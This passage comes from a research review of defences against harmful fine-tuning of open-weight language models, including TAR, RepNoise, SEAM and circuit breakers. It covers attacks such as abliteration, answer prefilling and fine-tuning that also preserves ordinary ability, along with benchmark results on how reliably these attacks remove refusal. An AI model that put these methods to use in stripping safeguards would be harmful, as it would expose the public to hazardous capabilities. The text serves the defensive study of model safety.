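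The five runs used the same text, so the order of the training steps decided how far each one got. This is easier to explain if TAR obstructs training than if it removes the knowledge, because a model that had to learn the subject from scratch should be less sensitive to shuffling. The result doesn't show which representations the more successful runs reached.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR models were vulnerable to certain prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues attributed this to hazardous material mistakenly included in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities. The vulnerability disappeared when they cleaned the data and retrained the models.

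### RepNoise: turning harmful representations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the material that fine-tuning would use. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}}=\ell_{\text{stability}}+\alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the ordinary loss on harmless answers. Subtracting the ascent term makes training raise the loss on harmful answers. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from Gaussian noise. Rosati and colleagues apply the noise and ascent terms at every layer.

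Circuit breakers push the activations for harmful text away from their old directions, and RMU pushes them all towards one fixed point. RepNoise tries to make them look like random noise. If the activations carried no information about the text, later layers could not use them to produce a harmful answer, and an attacker would have to rebuild the representations as well as the behaviour.

Even if the activations for harmful texts look like noise as a group, they can still carry information about each text. Suppose training gave each of 1,000 harmful texts its own fixed random vector. Together the vectors would look like noise, but each would still identify its text. Later layers could learn to decode them. A successful attack on RepNoise could therefore either restore the old activations or leave them scrambled and train later layers to decode them.

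In the main experiments, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness score from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 on a scale of 0 to 1. With RepNoise, the score rose only to between 0.08 and 0.13. This was the best case for the defender, who had trained on the same examples as the attacker. The defence also worked against types of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of its training, as long as the examples came from the same dataset.

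To find out where the protection came from, they held some layers fixed while training the defence. The table shows the harmfulness score after each of three attacks.

| Layers held fixed during defence training | Mildest attack | More data | Larger updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Last layer only | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
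| 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

RepNoise needs to change the early layers. When it could not, it gave no protection, and the mildest attack did more harm than it did to the undefended model. This is consistent with the 2026 finding by Lee and colleagues that an attack can remove refusal through the upper layers alone, since a defence confined to those layers leaves much in the lower layers that an attacker can use. Oddly, freezing only the last layer during the defence training let one attack succeed, while freezing layers 20–31, which include the last layer, did not. The defence may be sensitive to small differences in training, and Rosati and colleagues say it is sensitive to its settings.

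### What the probes found after an attack

Rosati and colleagues also read intermediate activations as if they were final outputs, and found that RepNoise had made harmful text less likely by a similar amount throughout the network. Training with only the stability and ascent terms reduced that likelihood mainly near the last layer, and this version of the defence failed under strong attacks.

Rosati and colleagues then trained linear probes to sort harmful from harmless text. The probes were less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original chat model, and a harmful fine-tuning attack did not make them more accurate. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning did not restore the information RepNoise had removed.

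This experiment comes closest of these studies to testing for restoration, because it includes the model before the defence, after the defence and after an attack. If the attack had restored the original model, probe accuracy should have returned to its original level. But we are not told whether the attack made the model harmful. If RepNoise blocked it, as it blocked the attacks in the main tests, we would expect probe accuracy to stay the same after the attack. The probe results also came from an earlier version of the defence with different settings, and they measured a model's ability to recognise harmful text, not to write it.

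Probes of the cases where RepNoise fails would be more informative, but Rosati and colleagues did not report any. They found that it failed against stronger attacks with more data, and against an attack that used harmful questions from a different dataset. Even harmless training could weaken it. After fine-tuning on one collection of harmless texts, a mild attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the attack came first.

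### SEAM: making harmful learning costly

SEAM comes from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), by Wang, Zhu and Wang. It leaves harmful fine-tuning free to make progress but tries to ensure that each step damages the model's other abilities. As *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* sets out the method, the central loss is the cosine similarity between two gradients:

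$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}=\frac{g_{\text{harm}}\cdot g_{\text{ord}}}{\lVert g_{\text{harm}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ord}}\rVert}$$

SEAM minimises the cosine between two gradients, one for the loss on harmful answers and one for the loss on ordinary answers. This turns the gradients in opposite directions, so a step that makes the model better at producing harmful answers makes it worse at producing ordinary ones. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely at the start and trains the model to refuse.

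If this works, the attacked model should show broad damage. Its activations should change on ordinary prompts as well as harmful ones, and it should resemble neither the safety-trained model nor the model before safety training.

A two-weight example shows a weakness in the trap. Suppose the harmful gradient is (1, 0) and the ordinary gradient is (−0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is −0.8. The table compares the effect of a small step against the harmful gradient alone with that of a small step against the sum of the two gradients.

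| Step of size 0.1 | Change in harmful loss | Change in ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful gradient only | −0.10 | +0.08 |
| Both gradients added | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A training step that combines the gradient for harmful answers with the gradient for the model's other abilities makes slower progress on harmful answers, but it no longer damages the model. When the two gradients are equally long, a small step using their sum lowers both losses unless they point in exactly opposite directions. SEAM therefore works best against an attacker who ignores the model's other abilities, but an attacker who wants a useful model has good reason to preserve them.

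### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and sorted them into those that try to stop harmful training from making progress, including TAR and RepNoise, and those that let it succeed but ruin the model, including SEAM. They argue that the developers of both kinds assumed the attacker would train only for harmfulness. Their own attack adds the loss on ordinary tasks to the harmful loss.

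They tested it on six defences. The table gives the change from each defended model to its attacked version, in percentage points. Every row but one covers three chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

| Defence | What it tries to do | Harmful answers | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limit progress after a simulated harmful step | +20 to +42 | +1 to +2 |
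| Vaccine | Make activations resist small disturbances | +50 to +71 | −2 to +3 |
| VAA | Protect the safety examples a model forgets most easily | +24 to +71 | −2 to +7 |
| Unlearn-Smooth | Unlearn in a way that small weight changes don't reverse | +74 | +26 |
| CTRAP | Make the model collapse after harmful training | +23 to +38 | +2 to +3 |
| SDD | Tie harmful prompts to unrelated answers | +69 to +71 | −2 to 0 |

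The attack made every defended model more harmful, and the models kept their general ability. The CTRAP and SDD results are the most relevant to SEAM because all three defences rely on the model destroying itself, which the CTRAP and SDD models did not do. Zloczower and colleagues say the attack also applies to TAR, RepNoise and SEAM, but they tested none of them.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The results are changes from the defended model, so they do not show how close each attacked model came to an undefended one. VAA's result on Qwen3-8B varied so much between runs that its average of 24 points is unreliable. Only one model was tested with Unlearn-Smooth, and its ability rose by 26 points under attack, so the defence must have damaged it badly.

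The main results also have no matching attack that trained only for harmfulness, so they can't show that the added loss was responsible. The added loss may not be essential, because a second attack raised SDD's harmful answers by 64 to 71 points with a purely harmful objective, though Llama-3.1-8B lost some ability. This attack began with unusually large updates to move the model out of the region the defence had shaped. Zloczower and colleagues have since revised the paper as *A Few Steps Further*, which uses only harmful examples and attributes the erosion of defences to continued training.

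They say these defences fail because each controls only the weights near the released model, or near the path an attacker is expected to take. This fits TAR's weakness against attacks that began with training on harmless text. They conjecture that an attacker can always unlock a capability that the model still contains. But they measured only answers and test scores, so their results don't show what unlocking changes inside the model.

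### Breaking the defences without fine-tuning

Attacking a model without training it can show whether a harmful ability survives a defence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* does this with abliteration, the weight edit that removes a refusal direction, and by starting the model's answer with a compliant phrase.

On one set of harmful prompts, abliteration raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 2% to 73% with SEAM, from 5% to 26% with TAR, and from 13% to 85% with no defense. Writing the start of the model's answer for it had a much smaller effect. The abliteration figures count a prompt as broken if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it, which makes the attack look more effective. With a single edit chosen in advance, the success rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

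The edit contains no harmful examples, so the SEAM model must already have had the ability to give harmful answers, blocked by a refusal mechanism much like an ordinary chat model's. SEAM had changed how the model would respond to training, but the harmful answers were still easy to elicit.

TAR's better result is less certain. On another test set, the same paper gives two success rates, 33% and 77%, for what should be the same abliteration attack against TAR. In a small Gemma model, abliteration worked 76% of the time. TAR had also removed much of the Llama model's general knowledge, which may have left it less able to answer harmful questions.

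The study also compared abliteration with a fine-tuning attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Attack | No added defence | RepNoise | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Abliteration | 99.0% | 87.0% | 98.0% | 83.0% |

RepNoise and SEAM gave almost no protection from fine-tuning here. The attack data was mostly ordinary examples with some harmful ones mixed in, so the attack resembled the combined objective that Zloczower and colleagues recommend. This may be why SEAM's trap had so little effect, although the study did not check whether the attacked model had kept its other abilities.

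In the second experiment, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the first. Both experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and prompts from the same collection, but they used different subsets of those prompts and different models to judge the answers.

The paper's own defence trains the model against a simulated abliteration. It cut abliteration's success rate from 99.0% to 65.0%, but fine-tuning still succeeded 76.8% of the time. Training a model to resist one way of removing refusal evidently does not prepare it for another. Adding this defence to TAR gave the best result against fine-tuning, which then succeeded 43.0% of the time, though abliteration still succeeded 67.0% of the time.

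### Old representations or a new route?

Fine-tuning could defeat these defences in the same two ways it could defeat circuit breakers. It could get past whatever was slowing the training down and restore the old activations, or it could teach later layers to work with the changed activations.

The evidence so far shows that obstacles to training can be avoided and that harmful abilities often survive, but not what fine-tuning changes inside the model to get past these defenses. Tamirisa and colleagues tracked the loss and the entropy of the model's predictions, both properties of its output. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* includes plots of activations, in which harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in the TAR model, less so in SEAM and least in the undefended model. But these models had gone through abliteration, not fine-tuning.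 The activations were also recorded after the models had written 128 tokens, so the plots may partly reflect the difference between a refusal and an answer.

Like circuit breakers, the refusal versions of these defences usually start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, so undoing the defence alone would not make the model comply freely. Researchers would therefore need to compare the attacked model with two earlier checkpoints, one from before the defence and one from before the model learned to refuse.

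To test TAR, researchers could save the model during the plateau in its loss and again after the loss has fallen. If the activations returned to their pre-TAR values as the loss fell, TAR had only delayed their restoration. For SEAM, researchers could compare an attack that trains only for harmfulness with one that also preserves ordinary ability. The first should cause broad damage if SEAM's trap works, and the second would show what happens when the trap fails.

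### Training what a model does after it loses refusal

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) shows that a developer can train the behaviour that appears once a model's refusal is removed. Removing refusal therefore does not have to expose what the model would have done before safety training.

In a harmless demonstration, Russinovich trained two versions of Qwen3-14B to produce a fixed marker phrase in response to certain prompts, one in its normal state and the other with a simulated abliteration switched on. Both also received the same training to keep refusing harmful requests and to behave normally otherwise. Russinovich trained each version three times and tested every run on 101 new prompts, before and after a real abliteration.

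| State of the model while it learned the marker | Marker before the edit | Marker after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 78.31% | 0.14% |
| Simulated abliteration | 0.55% | 99.98% |

The second version hardly ever showed the behaviour until abliteration removed its refusal direction. The original Qwen model did not show the behaviour, so abliteration can't have restored it from an earlier checkpoint. The first version's marker nearly vanished after abliteration, which suggests that a behaviour learned in the normal state can come to depend on the part of the activations that abliteration removes.

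The training had closely simulated this weight edit. Fine-tuning would be harder to anticipate, because it can change many more weights and can remove the marker.

Russinovich used the same principle to build a defence that trains the model to answer hazardous requests fluently but incorrectly once abliteration has removed its refusals. The defence doesn't try to protect refusal itself. In seven of the eight models tested, 51–90% of the answers contained an error that a judge model rated as fatal to the procedure. The marker experiment doesn't establish that these wrong answers depend on the attacked state as cleanly as the marker does.

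Further fine-tuning weakened the defence, and how much it helped the attacker depended on the fine-tuning data. The table shows results for the defended Qwen3-14B after abliteration. "Correct details" is the share of a procedure's critical elements that were correct in an answer.

| Fine-tuning after the edit | Answers with a fatal error | Correct details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 16.3% |
| Correct answers on harmless subjects | 42.4% | 16.0% |
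| Hazardous answers from another model | 29.5% | 38.0% |
| The same answers with errors added | 86.7% | 14.8% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data halved the defended model's rate of fatal errors by making its answers vaguer, but it recovered no correct details. Fine-tuning on another model's answers did improve accuracy, but the gain seems to have come from the data themselves. An undefended model got about 53% of the details right after abliteration. The same fine-tuning lowered that to 37.9%, almost exactly the defended model's score, and fine-tuning on falsified answers lowered it to 16.1%. Both models had largely learned to repeat the answers in the attack data.

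## Several safety methods tested under the same attacks

Running the same attacks on many defended models helps separate the effect of a safety method from the effect of an attack. Two large benchmarks have done this, but they recorded only answers and test scores, so they can't show what changed inside the models. Their results can still be evidence against internal explanations that predict particular patterns of behaviour.

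### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare 21 open-weight models under nine attacks. Six of the attacks fine-tune a model on harmful examples, for instance in French or with added jailbreak-like phrases. Two fine-tune it on harmless passages from books. The last optimises artificial input vectors to draw out harmful answers, without changing the weights.

For each fine-tuning attack on each model, the researchers ran 40 trials with different training settings. They kept the most harmful result in which the model retained at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. A judge model scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether it was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

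Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no added defence, reached 0.88 and averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks. The benchmark also included five defended versions of this model, each released by the developers of its defence. The defences were circuit breakers, latent adversarial training (LAT), TAR, ReFAT (which simulates the removal of refusal directions during training) and CRL (which extends circuit breakers by clustering the representations of harmful prompts).

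Only CRL and TAR did better than the undefended model. CRL lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks, where its worst-case score was 0.87. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, to about 0.76.

TAR's improvement came with a large loss of ability. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap was due to the TAR model often failing to give its answer as a letter, but it still scored only 24% under a more lenient grader. The cap on lost ability was relative to each model's starting score, so an attacked TAR model could pass with about 16%. TAR's benefit also depends on the judge. With a second judge model, its average under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

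Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, on three models each. TAR lowered the average malicious score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79, but it had no effect on the other two models. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning the settings of one defence, Booster, against this attack cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, scores were still at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. These defences can evidently make an attack take more effort, but they don't stop a determined attacker.

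### Similar scores, different failures

Two attacked models could both score 0.75 if one refused a quarter of harmful requests and answered the rest perfectly, while the other never refused but gave vaguer answers. Something similar happened in TamperBench. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model and about 9–13% for the circuit-breaker, LAT, ReFAT and CRL versions.

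Those four versions look alike even when refusals and answer quality are measured separately, but they could still have failed differently inside. In the circuit-breaker model, for example, an attack could lower the refusal rate by cancelling the rerouting, avoiding its trigger or building a way around it. Picking the most harmful of 40 runs also pushes every model's score towards the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to appear.

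The attacks here were also only loosely "the same", because the search could choose different settings for each model. One defended model might have needed a longer attack than another, and attacks of different lengths could do different internal damage even with identical data.

For studying activations, though, the search is useful because it produces attacked models that are about equally harmful and have kept most of their abilities, which removes two of the main confounds. Researchers could compare those models with their earlier checkpoints, using a common set of attack settings as a control.

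### Do attacked chat models converge on their base models?

TamperBench allows a partial test of restoration because it includes base and post-trained versions of the same models. If an attack first returned a post-trained model to its base state, continuing the attack should leave it in roughly the same state as the attacked base model, and the two should be about equally harmful.

Whether instruction-tuned models were more or less harmful than their base versions after malicious attacks depended on the model family. Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across these attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version, and the other Qwen3 sizes showed a similar pattern. In Llama 3, the instruction-tuned versions were usually more harmful than the base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. The table shows two parts of the score after malicious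 attacks, with specificity on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Version | Answers that were refusals | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 9% | 4.76 |
| | Post-trained | 15% | 4.60 |
| Llama 3, 1B | Base | 20% | 4.33 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 12% | 4.71 |
| Llama 3, 8B | Base | 10% | 4.78 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 10% | 4.82 |

In the 8B Llama models, the small difference in harmfulness came entirely from the quality of the answers. Attacks did not fully remove the base models' tendency to continue a prompt instead of answering it. Hossain and colleagues read ten outputs from each of several models after a LoRA attack. The instruction-tuned 8B Llama answered all ten requests directly, while the base version answered five directly.

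The attacked model therefore still tended to answer requests, which is evidence against a full return to the base model. But the attack data consisted of requests with answers, so the attack would have reinforced this tendency. The result is also compatible with a return to the pre-safety model, which would already have learned to follow instructions.

Qwen's extra refusals might be left over from safety training, but Qwen3-4B-Base refused four of the ten harmful requests before any attack, so it is a poor stand-in for a model with no safety training. After attacks, the post-trained and base versions of the 8-billion-parameter model refused at nearly the same rate (11% and 10%).

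Even perfect convergence in behavior would have been weak evidence of restoration, because two models trained heavily on the same harmful answers may behave alike when their internal states differ. The differences that did appear make it less likely that the attacks fully restore the base model, but they provide little evidence about whether the attacks restore the checkpoint just before safety training.

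### Eight ways to suppress the same knowledge

Che and colleagues made a similar comparison for unlearning. They used eight methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints for each. They then tested these models, plus a released TAR model, with five prompt-based attacks and six attacks on weights or activations.

The table shows each method's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, using the checkpoint that best suppressed the knowledge while keeping other abilities. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give 25%. The recovery column shows how much of the lost accuracy the best attack on weights or activations restored. The last column gives a conversation score out of 10, measured before the attacks. The original model scored 7.8 on this measure.

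| Method | Before attack | After best attack on weights or activations | Recovered | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 64% | 84% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 88% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 102% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 66% | 91% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 85% | 7.8 |

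(Gradient difference is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on harmless text. ELM trains a model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and PB&J learns projections that disrupt its activations on that subject.)

Seven of the eight methods lost most of their effect, even though they work in very different ways. Che and colleagues discount TAR's resistance because the model could barely hold a conversation. But the gradient-difference model was about as bad at conversation and still recovered 93% of its lost accuracy, so poor conversational ability alone can't explain TAR's resistance. TAR may have damaged the biology knowledge itself, or made it harder for fine-tuning to access.

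Che and colleagues' figure of 16 steps to undo unlearning is approximate, because their list of attack settings includes a few runs of 25 and 50 steps. Recovery could also be faster, with a single step on 64 passages from non-hazardous biology papers raising accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

One update on such text probably could not teach a model so many missing facts or build a complex new computation to retrieve them. The update more likely weakened the suppression or stopped hazardous biology from triggering it, as probably happened with the circuit breakers that failed after training on Wikipedia articles.

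### Do a few dimensions mean a few mechanisms?

Che and colleagues then looked for patterns across the attacks by measuring how much each of 11 attacks raised the biology accuracy of each of 65 models. In a principal component analysis of the results, three components accounted for 89% of the variation. They concluded that different attacks exploit models through "related mechanisms".

The analysis doesn't support a conclusion that strong. Suppose unlearning lowers the accuracy of three models by 10, 20 and 40 points, and two attacks each recover all of it. One attack restores the old activations, while the other builds a new path to the answer. Both columns would contain 10, 20 and 40, so a single component would explain all the variation even though the attacks work through different mechanisms.

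The real data probably contain some of this effect. The checkpoints came from all stages of unlearning, and a model that had lost little accuracy could regain only a little under any attack. Che and colleagues gave more weight to the better-unlearned models, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

The choice of attacks matters too, because the success rates of the five prompt-based attacks were highly correlated (0.78 to 0.97), so nearly half the columns carried much the same information. Fine-tuning attacks were less alike, with LoRA and full fine-tuning resembling each other less than prompt-based attacks resembled attacks on activations. Che and colleagues suggest that attacks on weights and activations work through different mechanisms from prompt-based ones.

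Nine models trained for refusal or compliance, including versions with circuit breakers, LAT and TAR, showed a similar pattern. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation in attack success, but this is less striking than it sounds because nine models can produce at most eight components.

The low-dimensional pattern can still help predict how vulnerable a model is to an attack that nobody has tried on it. It shows that some attacks tend to succeed on the same models, but it doesn't explain why.

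### Does pretraining pull models back?

If different safety methods are all fragile, there may be a general reason. Ji and colleagues propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to return them to what they learned in pretraining, because pretraining used far more data than safety training.

They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also encode it in fewer bits. Imagine a model trained on a large pretraining set $D_1$, a smaller safety set $D_2$ and a very small disturbing set $D_3$. As $D_3$ grows, the model compresses both other sets less well. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the rates at which its compression of $D_1$ and $D_2$ gets worse, the theorem implies that, up to a constant factor,

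$$\frac{v_2}{v_1}\approx\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

The theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas a real attacker fine-tunes a finished model on new data alone. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data. More importantly for comparing safety methods, the formula includes the sizes of the datasets but nothing about how the safety training worked, so it can't explain why TAR and circuit breakers gave such different results in Che and colleagues' tests.

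In one experiment, Ji and colleagues compared how hard it is to move a model forwards and backwards through supervised fine-tuning. They saved successive checkpoints, then trained each on answers written by another. The training loss was always lower when a later checkpoint learned from an earlier one, though sometimes only slightly (0.2320 versus 0.2327 in one case). They take this as evidence that models resist alignment. However, the two directions used different target answers, and more predictable answers produce a lower loss whatever the model's history.

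Their stronger evidence comes from training Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started safer but lost that safety faster during the unsafe training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as a restoring force that is stronger on models that have moved further from their pretrained state.

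Later experiments also found a rapid return but complicate the explanation for it. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained base models on safe answers for different lengths of time, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level however long the training on safe answers had lasted. Models trained to misbehave also recovered quickly when retrained on good advice.

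Their theory explains this without a special pull towards pretraining. In its simplest form, which covers a one-token answer and ignores similarities between tokens, the change in the probability $q$ of a safe answer is proportional to

$$q(1-q)\Big[-q\sum_i a_i^2+(1-q)\sum_j b_j^2+D\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of each safe answer, given that the answer is safe, and $b_j$ is the equivalent for unsafe answers. $D$ is the push from the new training data. The first two terms depend only on the model's current predictions, and Huang and colleagues call their combined effect the rebound force.

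Suppose a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time, and its unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. The rebound terms add up to −0.89 if the model always uses the same refusal, but only −0.08 if it spreads its refusals evenly over ten wordings. Narrow safety training should therefore be easier to reverse.

The experiments matched this prediction. Models trained on a single refusal sentence lost their safety faster than models trained on more varied answers, even when compared at the same level of safety. This also happened when the second stage used ordinary instructions instead of harmful examples. The ratio of dataset sizes alone would not predict this effect. But Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces inside the models, and their theory assumes that training examples keep influencing one another in much the same way throughout fine-tuning.

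They also found that a model can return to its earlier behaviour without fully returning to its earlier state. They took attacked versions of Gemma-2-2B whose safety had fallen back to its starting level and measured how well these models predicted the original safe answers. In one run, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the reference model, which had no safety training. In the attacked models, it ranged from −1.152 after the shortest safety training to −1.041 after the longest, which means they gave the tokens in the safe answers a typical probability 25–40% higher than the reference model did.

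Some of this increase could have come from the attack data, which used the same prompts as the safety data. A reference model given only the unsafe training would help rule this out. Still, the increase grew with the length of safety training, so at least part of it was probably left over from that training. This is evidence that the attack did not restore the whole network, because a fully restored model would make the same predictions as before. The attack could still have restored the activations that control refusal.

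The remnants may also make safety easier to restore. When Huang and colleagues retrained the attacked models on safe answers, those with longer initial safety training improved faster. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show whether RLHF, circuit breakers or tamper-resistance training leave similar remnants.

Changing what a model learns in pretraining is a more direct test of elasticity. If models return to what they learned in pretraining, removing harmful material from the pretraining data should make attacks less effective. In O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments, this held for knowledge of biological threats but not consistently for harmful behaviour, so elasticity may explain the return of knowledge better than the loss of refusal.
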